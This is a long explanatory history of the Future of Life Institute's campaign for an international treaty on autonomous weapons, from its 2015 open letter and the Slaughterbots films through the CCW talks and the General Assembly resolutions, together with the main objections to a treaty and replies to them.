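# The Future of Life Institute's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

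## From open letters to the UN floor, 2015 to 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded it in 2014 and is its president. Since 2015 it has campaigned for international law on autonomous weapons, at first through open letters and a short film, and later also by speaking in the United Nations meetings where governments discuss them.

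An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is an armed quadcopter that searches an area for people who fit a preset description and kills them. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however fast or sophisticated it is, as long as a person makes every targeting decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) excludes cruise missiles for the same reason.

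People who want rules for these weapons often use the term "meaningful human control" for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to limit when a weapon uses force. Davey reported in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), an update for FLI's website, that nearly every government at a UN meeting in April 2018 agreed that humans should keep control. The governments did not agree on what the term meant.

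### How the CCW works

Those meetings take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. By the end of 2021 it had 125 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in protocols annexed to it, and states do not all join the same ones. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, on subjects including landmines and incendiary weapons. Any party may propose another. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol, which banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them.

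The parties hold a Review Conference roughly every five years. The December 2016 conference created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which any party may attend and which reports to all the parties.

All of these bodies work by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a decision, even one that 124 governments support. At the Review Conferences this began as custom. The president of the 2001 conference stated for the record, in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. For the Group of Governmental Experts, the parties wrote the requirement into the mandate.

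Organisations such as FLI attend as observers. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) allow a non-governmental organisation to attend public meetings and circulate written contributions at its own cost. It may speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites it and the meeting approves. It has no part in decisions, and working groups normally meet in private. Only states may submit official working papers, as Wareham noted in *Report on Activities* (2018). Much of the campaigners' work therefore happens at side events, briefings for delegates held in the same building, often over lunch. These rights depend on the goodwill of every party. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with new restrictions on observers, so the annual meeting had to go ahead informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to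 Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

The main group campaigning in Geneva was, and still is, Stop Killer Robots, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its paper *The Way Forward to a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2017) described it as a coalition of more than 65 non-governmental organisations that wanted to ban autonomous weapons before armies fielded them. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it. FLI was a separate organisation, and Davey's April 2018 update, which asked readers to donate to the coalition, described the two as unaffiliated. They worked together more closely in later years.

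### The 2015 open letter

FLI entered the debate with an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, announced on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires at the opening of IJCAI, a large international AI conference. FLI's website dates the letter 9 February 2016, but the same page says it was announced on 28 July, and reports from the time confirm the year. GBH (2015), a Boston public broadcaster, carried a radio story about the letter on 28 July 2015, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) reported its presentation that day. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who announced the letter with Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped to organise it.

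In the letter's last sentence, the signatories called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This ban would presumably not cover a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, or an attacking weapon under adequate human control. The signatories did not define "offensive" or "meaningful", or say which body should negotiate the ban.

The 2015 open letter focused mostly on who would end up with autonomous weapons. It accepted that the weapons can spare the soldiers of the army that owns them, and that this may make a government readier to go to war, but it did not weigh one effect against the other. It warned that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be practically inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so they would become cheap to mass-produce and turn into "the Kalashnikovs of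 tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to assassinate opponents or to kill members of one ethnic group.

This argument relies on autonomous weapons being cheap, but if small groups can build them from ordinary parts, a treaty among states may not keep the weapons from those groups. The signatories replied that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that those treaties had worked. Tegmark explained how two years later, in a remark that Cussins quoted in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (2017). He said the ban on bioweapons created a stigma so strong that there is almost no bioterrorism today, even though some states cheated, which suggests that a ban can largely succeed without stopping every violator.

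A day after the launch, Tegmark counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other signatories. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, so researchers made up about 15% of the total. FLI's page now shows 34,378 signatures. The press wrote about Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, but the letter's claim about what AI would soon make possible got stronger support from 14 current or past presidents of AI and robotics associations, and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff.

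### "Slaughterbots"

Governments took more than two years after that to hold a formal meeting of experts. The Group of Governmental Experts was due to start in April 2017, but its first session was postponed to 13–17 November because the CCW was short of money. Parties had not paid their dues, and Brazil, the largest debtor, had paid nothing since 2010. Delegates from 86 countries attended the session.

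On the opening day, Russell screened *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes produced by FLI, at a Stop Killer Robots side event. Russell wrote the film with Matt Wood, and Stewart Sugg directed it, according to the credits on shortfil.ms' *Slaughterbots* (2017). Some reporters thought the coalition had made it. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* named Stop Killer Robots as the producer, but Wareham, who ran the coalition, credited FLI.

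In the film, a technology executive pitches tiny drones that each carry a small explosive charge. He shows a bomber releasing $25 million worth of them over a city, enough to kill half its people, "the bad half". The buyer only has to describe the enemy, and a targeting profile appears on screen with fields for age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity. Then other people get hold of the weapons. According to ChannelNews' *AI Experts Make A Movie, In Bid To Stop New Killer drones*, swarms break into buildings by sacrificing the lead drones against walls and windows, and the dead include thousands of university students and one side of the US Senate. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists and that there is little time to act. The film makes the same argument as the 2015 letter, but it shows only the sale and the massacre, not the arms race between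 them.

By April 2018 people had watched the film about 60 million times, by FLI's count, though some critics called its scenario unrealistic. Wareham judged the film central to the press coverage of the Geneva meetings but did not link it to any change in a government's position. That week, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 22. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated that they opposed a ban, and France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration as a compromise. The parties agreed to hold ten more days of talks in 2018.

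### The pledge and the 2018 statement

After the next session, in April 2018, Davey counted 26 states in favour of a ban and five that rejected negotiations on new law: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because decisions required consensus, any one of the five could have blocked negotiations.

Researchers, however, had just won a concession without involving any government. When KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, planned an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company, Walsh organised a boycott by more than 50 AI and robotics researchers. Within a week, KAIST promised not to research autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control.

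FLI's next initiative was a pledge, which it presented on 18 July 2018 at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The news site Common Dreams reported that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, including Musk, the three founders of DeepMind and Jeffrey Dean, who led AI research at Google.

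The 2015 letter asked governments to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is a promise about the signatories' own conduct, so it takes effect on signature and no state can block it. It also binds nobody else, and only the signatories' reputation enforces it. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher in Montreal who signed, thought reputation might be quite effective. He pointed out that American companies stopped making landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty against them. But the shaming in his example depended on a ban that other countries had already adopted. The pledge allows for this by also calling on governments for international "norms, regulations and laws", and it describes the signatories' promise as what they can do while such laws are missing. The signatories also dropped the 2015 letter's word "offensive". Their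 principle is that no one should ever delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life, which also covers defensive weapons that kill people.

A month later, at the CCW's August session, a speaker read out the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018), which repeated the full text of the 2015 letter on behalf of nearly 4,000 researchers. The speaker added a plea from 137 heads of AI and robotics companies and reported that nearly 240 organisations now backed the pledge. At the end of the statement, FLI asked states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol, and offered technical help on definitions and human control. This request was more specific than anything in the letter, whose signatories had asked for a ban. FLI was now presenting them as supporters of a particular diplomatic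 step.

The August meeting reached no conclusion on a ban. Over 2018 and 2019, the Group produced eleven guiding principles that reaffirm the relevance of existing humanitarian law. FLI set out its own position at greater length in a June 2020 paper.

### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

The Review Conference of 13–17 December 2021 was the first since the Group of Governmental Experts began its work, and supporters of a treaty wanted it to give the Group a mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most of the countries that spoke at the September session called for a binding instrument, and that Chile, Mexico and Brazil urged the parties to open negotiations. At the session in early December, a draft of the Group's report proposed that a new group should "negotiate an instrument" in 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*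 reports that on the last day of that session a few states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove the passage. The Review Conference therefore opened without any recommendation from the Group.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to agree on an ambitious plan for restrictions, but they agreed only to hold ten more days of talks in 2022. Under the new mandate, the Group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the existing protocols and "other options". This wording allowed for a new protocol but didn't require anyone to work towards one, and every state kept its veto over any measures. Austria's delegation warned of endless discussion and rejected the idea that something was better than nothing, as Acheson recounted in *CCW Report, Vol.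 9, No. 12* (2021). The American delegation replied that disappointment was not failure, and that multilateral work meant carrying on until everyone could agree.

Accounts differ on which governments obstructed a treaty. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) singled out Russia and the United States, which were both developing such weapons and preferred a code of conduct. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan alongside the United States. In *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Acheson, who campaigns for disarmament, blamed Russia most for the final day, when its delegates repeatedly answered proposals by saying that their position had not changed. The CCW takes no votes, so no roll call can settle the question, and a government that disliked the idea of a treaty could stay quiet while another objected.

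FLI was more active in this round than in any before it. In its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*, it reported to the UN that it had taken part in the Group's 2021 sessions and had addressed an intergovernmental conference on human control of weapons at the Austrian foreign minister's invitation. On 30 November it released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, which it hoped would influence the delegates. The film drew over 10 million views in three weeks.

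FLI's demands had also changed, and no longer distinguished between offensive and defensive weapons. FLI now backed the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (2021), ICRC president Peter Maurer urged the conference to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to strictly regulate the rest.

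Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, attended the conference (Jones, *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, 2021). FLI spoke in the general debate on 14 December and again in the closing session on 17 December, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. In the closing session, Brazil, Chile and Mexico jointly said they were willing to seek a treaty outside the CCW. Klare named the obvious alternative, the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough.

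## What FLI asks for, and the objections

### From a ban to two tiers

In its June 2020 position paper, *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), FLI called a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons the ideal outcome for humanity, but it was pessimistic about getting one. It expected "incremental progress at best" from the CCW, where every party had to agree, and thought the countries leading the development of these weapons might not accept a ban anyway. FLI was therefore also willing to support intermediate steps, such as national laws, political declarations, legal reviews of new weapons, and agreements outside the CCW on how much human control a weapon needs. It hoped these would meanwhile keep people in control and build political will for a treaty.

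In 2020, FLI wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. This definition excluded missile defences, because they shoot at objects, and drones whose operators approve each attack.

FLI now uses a broader definition and asks for a two-tier treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The treaty would prohibit those that target people, are highly unpredictable or operate beyond meaningful human control, according to FLI's campaign page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. FLI described the rules for the others in a May 2024 submission to the UN, published in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a UN collection of views from governments and organisations. These weapons could attack only targets that are military by nature. Their users would have to limit where, when and how often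 the weapons attack, and keep them away from concentrations of civilians. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

The United States also says it supports a two-tier approach. With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it proposed draft articles that would rule out autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. But several governments pointed out in the UN collection that existing law already prohibits such weapons. Governments can therefore agree on two tiers and still disagree about FLI's main addition, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

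Both tiers depend on what counts as meaningful human control. In *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (2026), Maggie Munro and Anna Hehir of FLI listed four requirements in April 2026:

- People make informed moral and legal assessments and take responsibility for them.
- The weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- Its users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation.
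- Nothing in the system changes without informed human judgement and review.

Munro and Hehir added that a "human in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control. An operator who has two seconds to approve each target and doesn't know why the software chose it would presumably fail the first requirement. But the list contains no thresholds, so it can't be used to decide how many hours or square kilometres are too many.

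In its May 2024 submission, Russia recommended many of the same precautions, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale. But it rejected the term "meaningful human control" as politicised and without legal bearing, and wanted each state to choose its own methods. The United States also avoids the term and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the situation. The United Kingdom uses the term but sees no need for new law. These governments disagree with FLI more about whether a treaty should bind them than about what good practice is.

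### Three weapons under FLI's rules

A ship's anti-missile gun, such as the American Phalanx, detects an incoming missile and fires on its own, because a sailor would be too slow. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists the Phalanx among existing autonomous weapons. FLI's rules would regulate such a gun because it targets objects, protects a small area and has a crew nearby who can switch it off. Several governments want to exclude these defences from a treaty, arguing that they follow fixed rules and that armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. FLI's wording doesn't settle whether a gun that also fires at aircraft or small boats with people aboard counts as targeting people.

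A loitering munition that seeks radars is harder to classify. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes. A military radar is an acceptable target under FLI's rules, and each munition can attack only once. If it searches a small area for half an hour, far from any airport, it probably belongs with the regulated weapons. If it searches a whole region for a day, its operator can't know which radar it will hit or who will be near it, and the weapon may be unpredictable enough to prohibit. FLI doesn't specify how large an area or how long a search would move the weapon from regulated to prohibited. Russia's preferred definition covers only uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", so it would probably exclude the munition entirely.

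FLI would prohibit a small drone that picks out people by their appearance, however accurate it is. But it can be unclear whether a drone fits that description. If a soldier chooses one person on a screen and the drone only follows and strikes that person, a human has selected the target. The same drone might leave the factory with software that recognises tanks, and an update could later enable it to recognise people. FLI's fourth requirement is meant to prevent such changes, but an inspector could not detect them by looking at the hardware.

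Disputes like these are one reason some governments want an agreed definition before they negotiate. In *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), FLI replied that states began negotiating the treaty on cluster munitions without a definition and agreed on one only at the end.

### The moral line and accountability

FLI's most basic argument is that machines should not make decisions about life and death. FLI argued in 2020 that if governments let machines make such decisions in war, they will find it hard to insist on human responsibility in courts or hospitals.

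Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is one of the campaign's best-known critics, but he gave an example that supports this. His Army team once encountered a young girl whom the rules of war would have let them shoot as an enemy combatant, but nobody considered it, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. Scharre thought a robot programmed to follow the law would have fired.

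Sceptical governments reply that machines may protect civilians better. In the UN collection, the United States argued that weapons that select their own targets can be more precise than those that don't, and Russia argued that they reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Russia also listed the operator's "moral, religious or ethical beliefs" among the causes of error, though such beliefs saved the girl in Scharre's example.

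FLI doesn't really refute the claim that autonomous weapons could be more precise. In 2020 it accepted that AI that supports human decisions might reduce civilian casualties. In its guide for diplomats, it answered that autonomous weapons could cause mass destruction because of their speed and scale. This is a different objection, since a weapon can be accurate in each attack and still be dangerous in large numbers. FLI also conceded that the weapons may one day comply better with the laws of war, but warned that a machine that is better at telling people apart is also a better tool for genocide. The moral argument therefore can't rely on the claim that machines make more mistakes.

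FLI thinks judges may struggle to assign responsibility when a weapon kills people its user didn't intend to kill. The United Kingdom answered that the law never transfers responsibility to a machine, and Russia placed it on the official who gives the order. But saying who should answer for an attack doesn't make a conviction possible. Prosecutors would often have to show that a commander knew or should have known what the weapon would do, which is harder when the weapon is unpredictable. Moldova raised this problem in its submission, warning that autonomous weapons could protect commanders from war crimes charges.

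The United Kingdom, the United States and Russia all consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. It forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires many states to review new weapons before using them. But as Russia noted, the rule doesn't specify how to carry out a review or require governments to publish the result. Russia thought a universal procedure would be futile. FLI agrees with the ICRC that there is a gap in how the law defines human control, and secret national reviews do little to reassure it.

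### Unpredictability and escalation

FLI doubts that any training data can capture the confusion of war. It also expects armies to make their weapons deliberately unpredictable to defeat enemy defences. When two such systems meet, they may react to each other faster than people can intervene, and a small incident may grow into a "flash war". Scharre shares this worry, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast he compared such a war to stock market flash crashes, in which trading programs interact within milliseconds. Nobody has the authority to suspend a war the way an exchange can suspend trading.

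As evidence, FLI cites a wargame in which the American think tank RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A wargame can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

The United States and Russia regard the risk as an engineering problem that they already have reason to solve, because no commander wants a weapon that starts fights by itself. Both recommend realistic testing and trained operators, and Russia also recommends a way to end a mission in an emergency. The United States points to its Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which have selected targets for decades. These systems are weak evidence about escalation, though, because shooting down a missile is a much narrower job than attacking an enemy who also has autonomous weapons.

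The escalation argument also fits FLI's treaty imperfectly. A war between major powers seems more likely to start with attacks on ships, radars or aircraft than with small drones hunting individuals, and the treaty would regulate many of the weapons used in such attacks rather than ban them. FLI's limits on area, duration and number of attacks would help more than an off switch, because the fear is that people will have no time to use one.

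FLI's second argument about escalation is that governments will go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their soldiers. Kyle Bogosian, a soldier who wrote about autonomous weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this reasoning would also justify banning body armour and medics. His comparison shows that sparing soldiers can't be wrong in itself, but it doesn't settle whether removing nearly all of them from an attack would change a government's decision about going to war.

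### Cheap drones and mass destruction

FLI's most disputed claim is that small autonomous drones could become a new weapon of mass destruction. One person could launch a thousand of them, while flying a thousand piloted drones takes roughly a thousand pilots. Stuart Russell told Crowder (2017) that within a few months his field could build a quadcopter that finds a particular person inside a building. He guessed that if a government ran a wartime crash programme, a miniature, armed, mass-produced version would take less than two years.

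FLI released the film "Slaughterbots" in November 2017. In the IEEE Spectrum article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre called it effective propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He thought its story depended on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quoted in full: governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody will have an effective defence, governments will fail to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists will carry out large coordinated attacks. He considered these questionable at best. He argued that armies were already learning to jam and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film.

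Scharre also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons whatever governments signed. And since the drones in the film strike quite selectively, he wasn't sure that a ban would cover them. The treaty FLI now asks for would cover them, because it would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however selective they are.

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of FLI. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also argued that history contradicted Scharre's view of bans, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

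In a final response, excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions would react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he pointed to a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He expected armed groups to launch larger, more autonomous attacks and eventually use swarms, but not on a scale that amounted to mass destruction.

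Others agree with FLI about the danger but don't share its confidence in a treaty. A writer at Lawfare estimated that the computer for an autonomous drone would fit in the space of a sugar cube, but considered the weapons inevitable. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, argues that weapons of mass destruction are already accessible, citing the $500 drones carrying explosives that have transformed the war in Ukraine. If that is right, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons may miss much of the danger.

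A treaty could still limit supply. Scharre is probably right that no law can stop a skilled group from building a few crude drones. But the massacre in the film would take thousands of reliable ones, which would most likely come from factories that produce for governments. A ban could keep those factories from opening.

### A test for AI, and the example of biological weapons

FLI also wants the treaty because it sees autonomous weapons as an early test of whether governments can cooperate to restrain AI. In 2020 it wrote that if governments fail this test, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they could avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

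However, autonomous weapons may be an unusually hard test. In a 2024 presentation, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued that the weapons governments ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They said that autonomous weapons are not inherently either and that too many already exist, so they preferred limits on the weapons' use and autonomy to a ban that armies would reject. The comparison with AGI is also loose, because small drones use ordinary parts, while the most advanced AI has so far needed large data centres, which are easier to find. A failed weapons treaty would be discouraging, but neither failure nor success would show whether limits on AGI are achievable.

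FLI cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as proof that a ban can work, although the convention has no enforcement mechanism. FLI would like a treaty on autonomous weapons to have one, but considers the convention beneficial without it. Tegmark attributes the benefit to the stigma the convention created, and adds that almost all funding for biotechnology is now civilian. FLI also notes in its guide that states agreed on the convention during the Cold War, while they still disagreed about some of its definitions.

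These are good answers to anyone who says that rivals can't negotiate or that a treaty is useless unless everyone obeys it. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, yet the norm survived. But biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and can infect the side that uses them, so most armies gave up little by renouncing them. An army that gave up autonomous weapons might lose a real advantage, especially where jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots. Bioterrorism is also rare, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to stigma and how much to the difficulty of making the weapons.

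Stigma also works best when people can recognise a violation. With autonomous weapons they often can't, because a drone's wreckage may look the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

### Evidence from the battlefield

In 2020 FLI wrote that, to its knowledge, every system then used in drone warfare had a human in the loop. FLI now says on its campaign page that "Slaughterbots are here", using the film's title as a name for autonomous weapons. It claims there that armies have used autonomous weapons on the battlefield, which is hard to prove, but it does not claim that the weapons have killed civilians.

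The first well-known case came from the civil war in Libya. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported that, according to a UN report, autonomous weapons "may have killed" people there in 2020, for the first time. Russell (2022) stated without qualification that some current conflicts already involved such weapons. For Ukraine, FLI's guide cites a New York Times report of July 2024 on local companies whose drones track and attack targets autonomously, but it also states that "independently verified accounts are limited". FLI keeps a database of autonomous weapons on the market, which is good evidence that companies sell them but not of how armies use them.

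Munro and Hehir were franker in April 2026, writing that outsiders "cannot fully know" how an army uses AI unless the army confirms it, and that victims and witnesses can't be sure whether a human controlled an attack. They suggested clues such as swarms, unusually many strikes, or an attack where there is no stable data link or GPS signal. None of these is conclusive. The United States and Israel said they carried out 4,000 strikes on Iran in four days, for example, but software that suggests targets can speed up a campaign even if people approve every strike. A drone without a link may be finishing an attack on a target its pilot chose before losing contact.

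The best-documented death in the newsletter illustrates the same problem. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and The Independent uncovered the first case in which a government confirmed that an AI-assisted strike had killed a civilian, in Iraq in 2024. The case is evidence that AI already plays a part in civilian deaths, but not that a weapon chose the victim by itself, and FLI's treaty would not necessarily have covered the strike.

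Autonomous weapons have very probably been used in combat, and some have probably killed people. The number of deaths is unknown, as is whether any were civilians. FLI sees this uncertainty as an argument for new law, since nobody can hold an army accountable for something that only the army can see. The uncertainty is also a problem for the treaty, because its members would find it just as hard to tell when one of them had broken it.

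### Between a treaty and nothing

Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says that autonomous weapons cause casualties in Ukraine every day. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, written in 2026 before governments agreed on a text that September, he argued that the debate had wrongly become a choice between a binding treaty and nothing. His institute's research found that policymakers were considering many other options, including political declarations and guidance on how existing law applies. Some saw these as steps that could change behaviour and prepare for later law. Others feared that a weak agreement would use up the chance for a strong one.

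FLI's position in 2020 was close to Blanchard's, since it described a wide range of useful measures between no rules and a ban. By 2024 it was less patient with such measures. In its guide, FLI describes the commitments in the United States' 2023 declaration on military AI as among the weakest of the non-binding proposals. It also complains that opponents of a treaty use every new round of talks as a reason to keep talking. The CCW's record supports that complaint. But Blanchard thinks governments may agree on more than they realise, because their public statements leave out much of what they would accept. He admits that the opposite is also possible, and that a fuller debate might make agreement harder.

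## Taking the issue to the General Assembly, 2022 to 2025

Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly because no single government can block a decision there. The Assembly also includes all 193 UN members, while the CCW had only 127 parties in 2024. FLI complained in its guide for diplomats that the CCW discusses only the law of war and so largely ignores human rights, ethics and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.

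But Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding. A majority can use one to open treaty negotiations, but no government has to join the resulting treaty, and the governments most likely to stay out are those building the weapons. FLI argues in its guide that treaties also influence countries that don't join. The United States, Russia and China never ratified the 1997 treaty against landmines, yet according to FLI all three adopted policies that limit their use or production. This example is less convincing now, because in December 2025 Russia cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the landmine treaty, and several countries reportedly intended to leave it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. FLI also argues, more convincingly, that if autonomous weapons are cheap enough for small armies and armed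 groups, a treaty among neighbouring countries could slow their spread within a region even if no major power joined.

### Regional conferences

In October 2022, more than seventy states backed international rules on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. Supporters then began to gather commitments region by region, starting with a conference in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February 2023. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states took part. In the Belén Communiqué, they called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. Max Tegmark made a statement at the conference for FLI. FLI's *Progress on Autonomous Weapons!* (2023) describes the conference as part of an effort at "gradually sidelining" the Geneva forum.

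That same month, the United States promoted a different approach at a summit on military AI in The Hague, where it presented a political declaration that prohibited no autonomous weapons. Sixty countries took part in the summit, and their joint call to action set no limits on the weapons either. FLI's Mark Brakel and Anna Hehir hosted a panel there with Stuart Russell.

More regional calls for treaty negotiations came in 2023, from the Ibero-American Summit in March and the fifteen members of the Caribbean Community in September. Luxembourg hosted a conference in April and the Philippines hosted one in December. FLI lists all four meetings in its guide but does not claim a role in any of them.

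In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026. They had no power to compel governments to do so, but the date gave supporters a deadline to cite. FLI reported the appeal but has no documented role in it.

### The first resolution

Disarmament resolutions go to the First Committee, where every UN member has a vote, and then to the full Assembly. In November 2023 the committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 (Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia), with 8 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December as Resolution 78/241.

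The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems that autonomous weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to write a report. It did not open negotiations, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty. FLI's guide names ten states that opposed new law, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. Only two of the ten, India and Russia, voted against the resolution.

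There is no record of FLI helping to draft the resolution or to win votes for it.

### Freetown and Vienna, April 2024

Sierra Leone hosted a conference of West African states in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024. Hehir and Brakel attended. FLI's *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons* says the institute was proud to have "supported" the meeting, but does not specify whether it gave money, advice or something else. The delegates discussed the dangers of armed groups in the Sahel acquiring autonomous weapons and of recognition software trained mainly on pictures of white soldiers. In the Freetown Communiqué, they called for new legally binding rules.

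Less than two weeks later, on 29 and 30 April, Austria's foreign ministry held the first global conference on autonomous weapons organised by a government, at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. It was titled "Humanity at the Crossroads". Delegations from 144 states attended, 17 more than were party to the CCW. Munro and Hehir put the number of participants from civil society, universities, media and industry at more than 1,000, while FLI's general newsletter reported over 900 people, including diplomats.

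Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and co-founded FLI, gave a keynote speech at the conference and joined a panel. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, and Emilia Javorsky, who directed its Futures programme, also took part in panels. FLI's newsletters don't report what any of them argued, but they do report that the conference covered genocide, weapons that target people, the spread of autonomous weapons, and whether deterrence would fail if every kind of group had them. These are also FLI's main concerns, and Munro and Hehir thought the CCW had neglected them.

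Among the other speakers, Harold Koh, a professor of international law at Yale, feared that AI would let everyone involved in an attack disclaim responsibility and so undo the principles of the Nuremberg trials. Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House wanted more systems like Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, and no more like Lavender, software that reportedly helped the Israeli army choose people to attack in Gaza. Her contrast fits FLI's distinction between targeting objects and targeting people. But Lavender only recommended targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

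Much of the discussion was about where to negotiate. Many speakers wanted the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. Some governments objected that this would create an unhelpful parallel process, or that a treaty negotiated there would be less inclusive than one from the CCW. Munro and Hehir ridiculed the second objection because the Assembly has 66 more members than the CCW. They were right about the numbers, but the objection makes more sense if "inclusive" means keeping the main military powers in the negotiations. Their reply to the first objection was stronger, since the governments raising it were promoting a parallel declaration of their own.

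At the end, Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director of disarmament, presented a chair's summary that affirmed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" towards an international legal instrument. The summary has no legal force. It was Austria's document, which the delegations did not negotiate or vote on, so a state's attendance did not mean that it agreed. Governments could associate themselves with the text afterwards, but this was a political gesture that did not commit them to any particular treaty.

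FLI used its June, July and August newsletters to ask states to associate themselves with the summary, and it circulated a one-page appeal that other readers could send to their foreign ministries. Portugal, Pakistan, Cambodia, Colombia, Lesotho and Samoa joined within two weeks that August.

### The Secretary-General's report and the second resolution

FLI also helped gather responses for the report the Assembly had requested. It told readers where to send their views, recommended no more than two pages and offered to comment on drafts. It also suggested basing responses on the Vienna summary. Some of the agreement among organisations' responses may therefore reflect FLI's advice, though governments had their own reasons for what they submitted.

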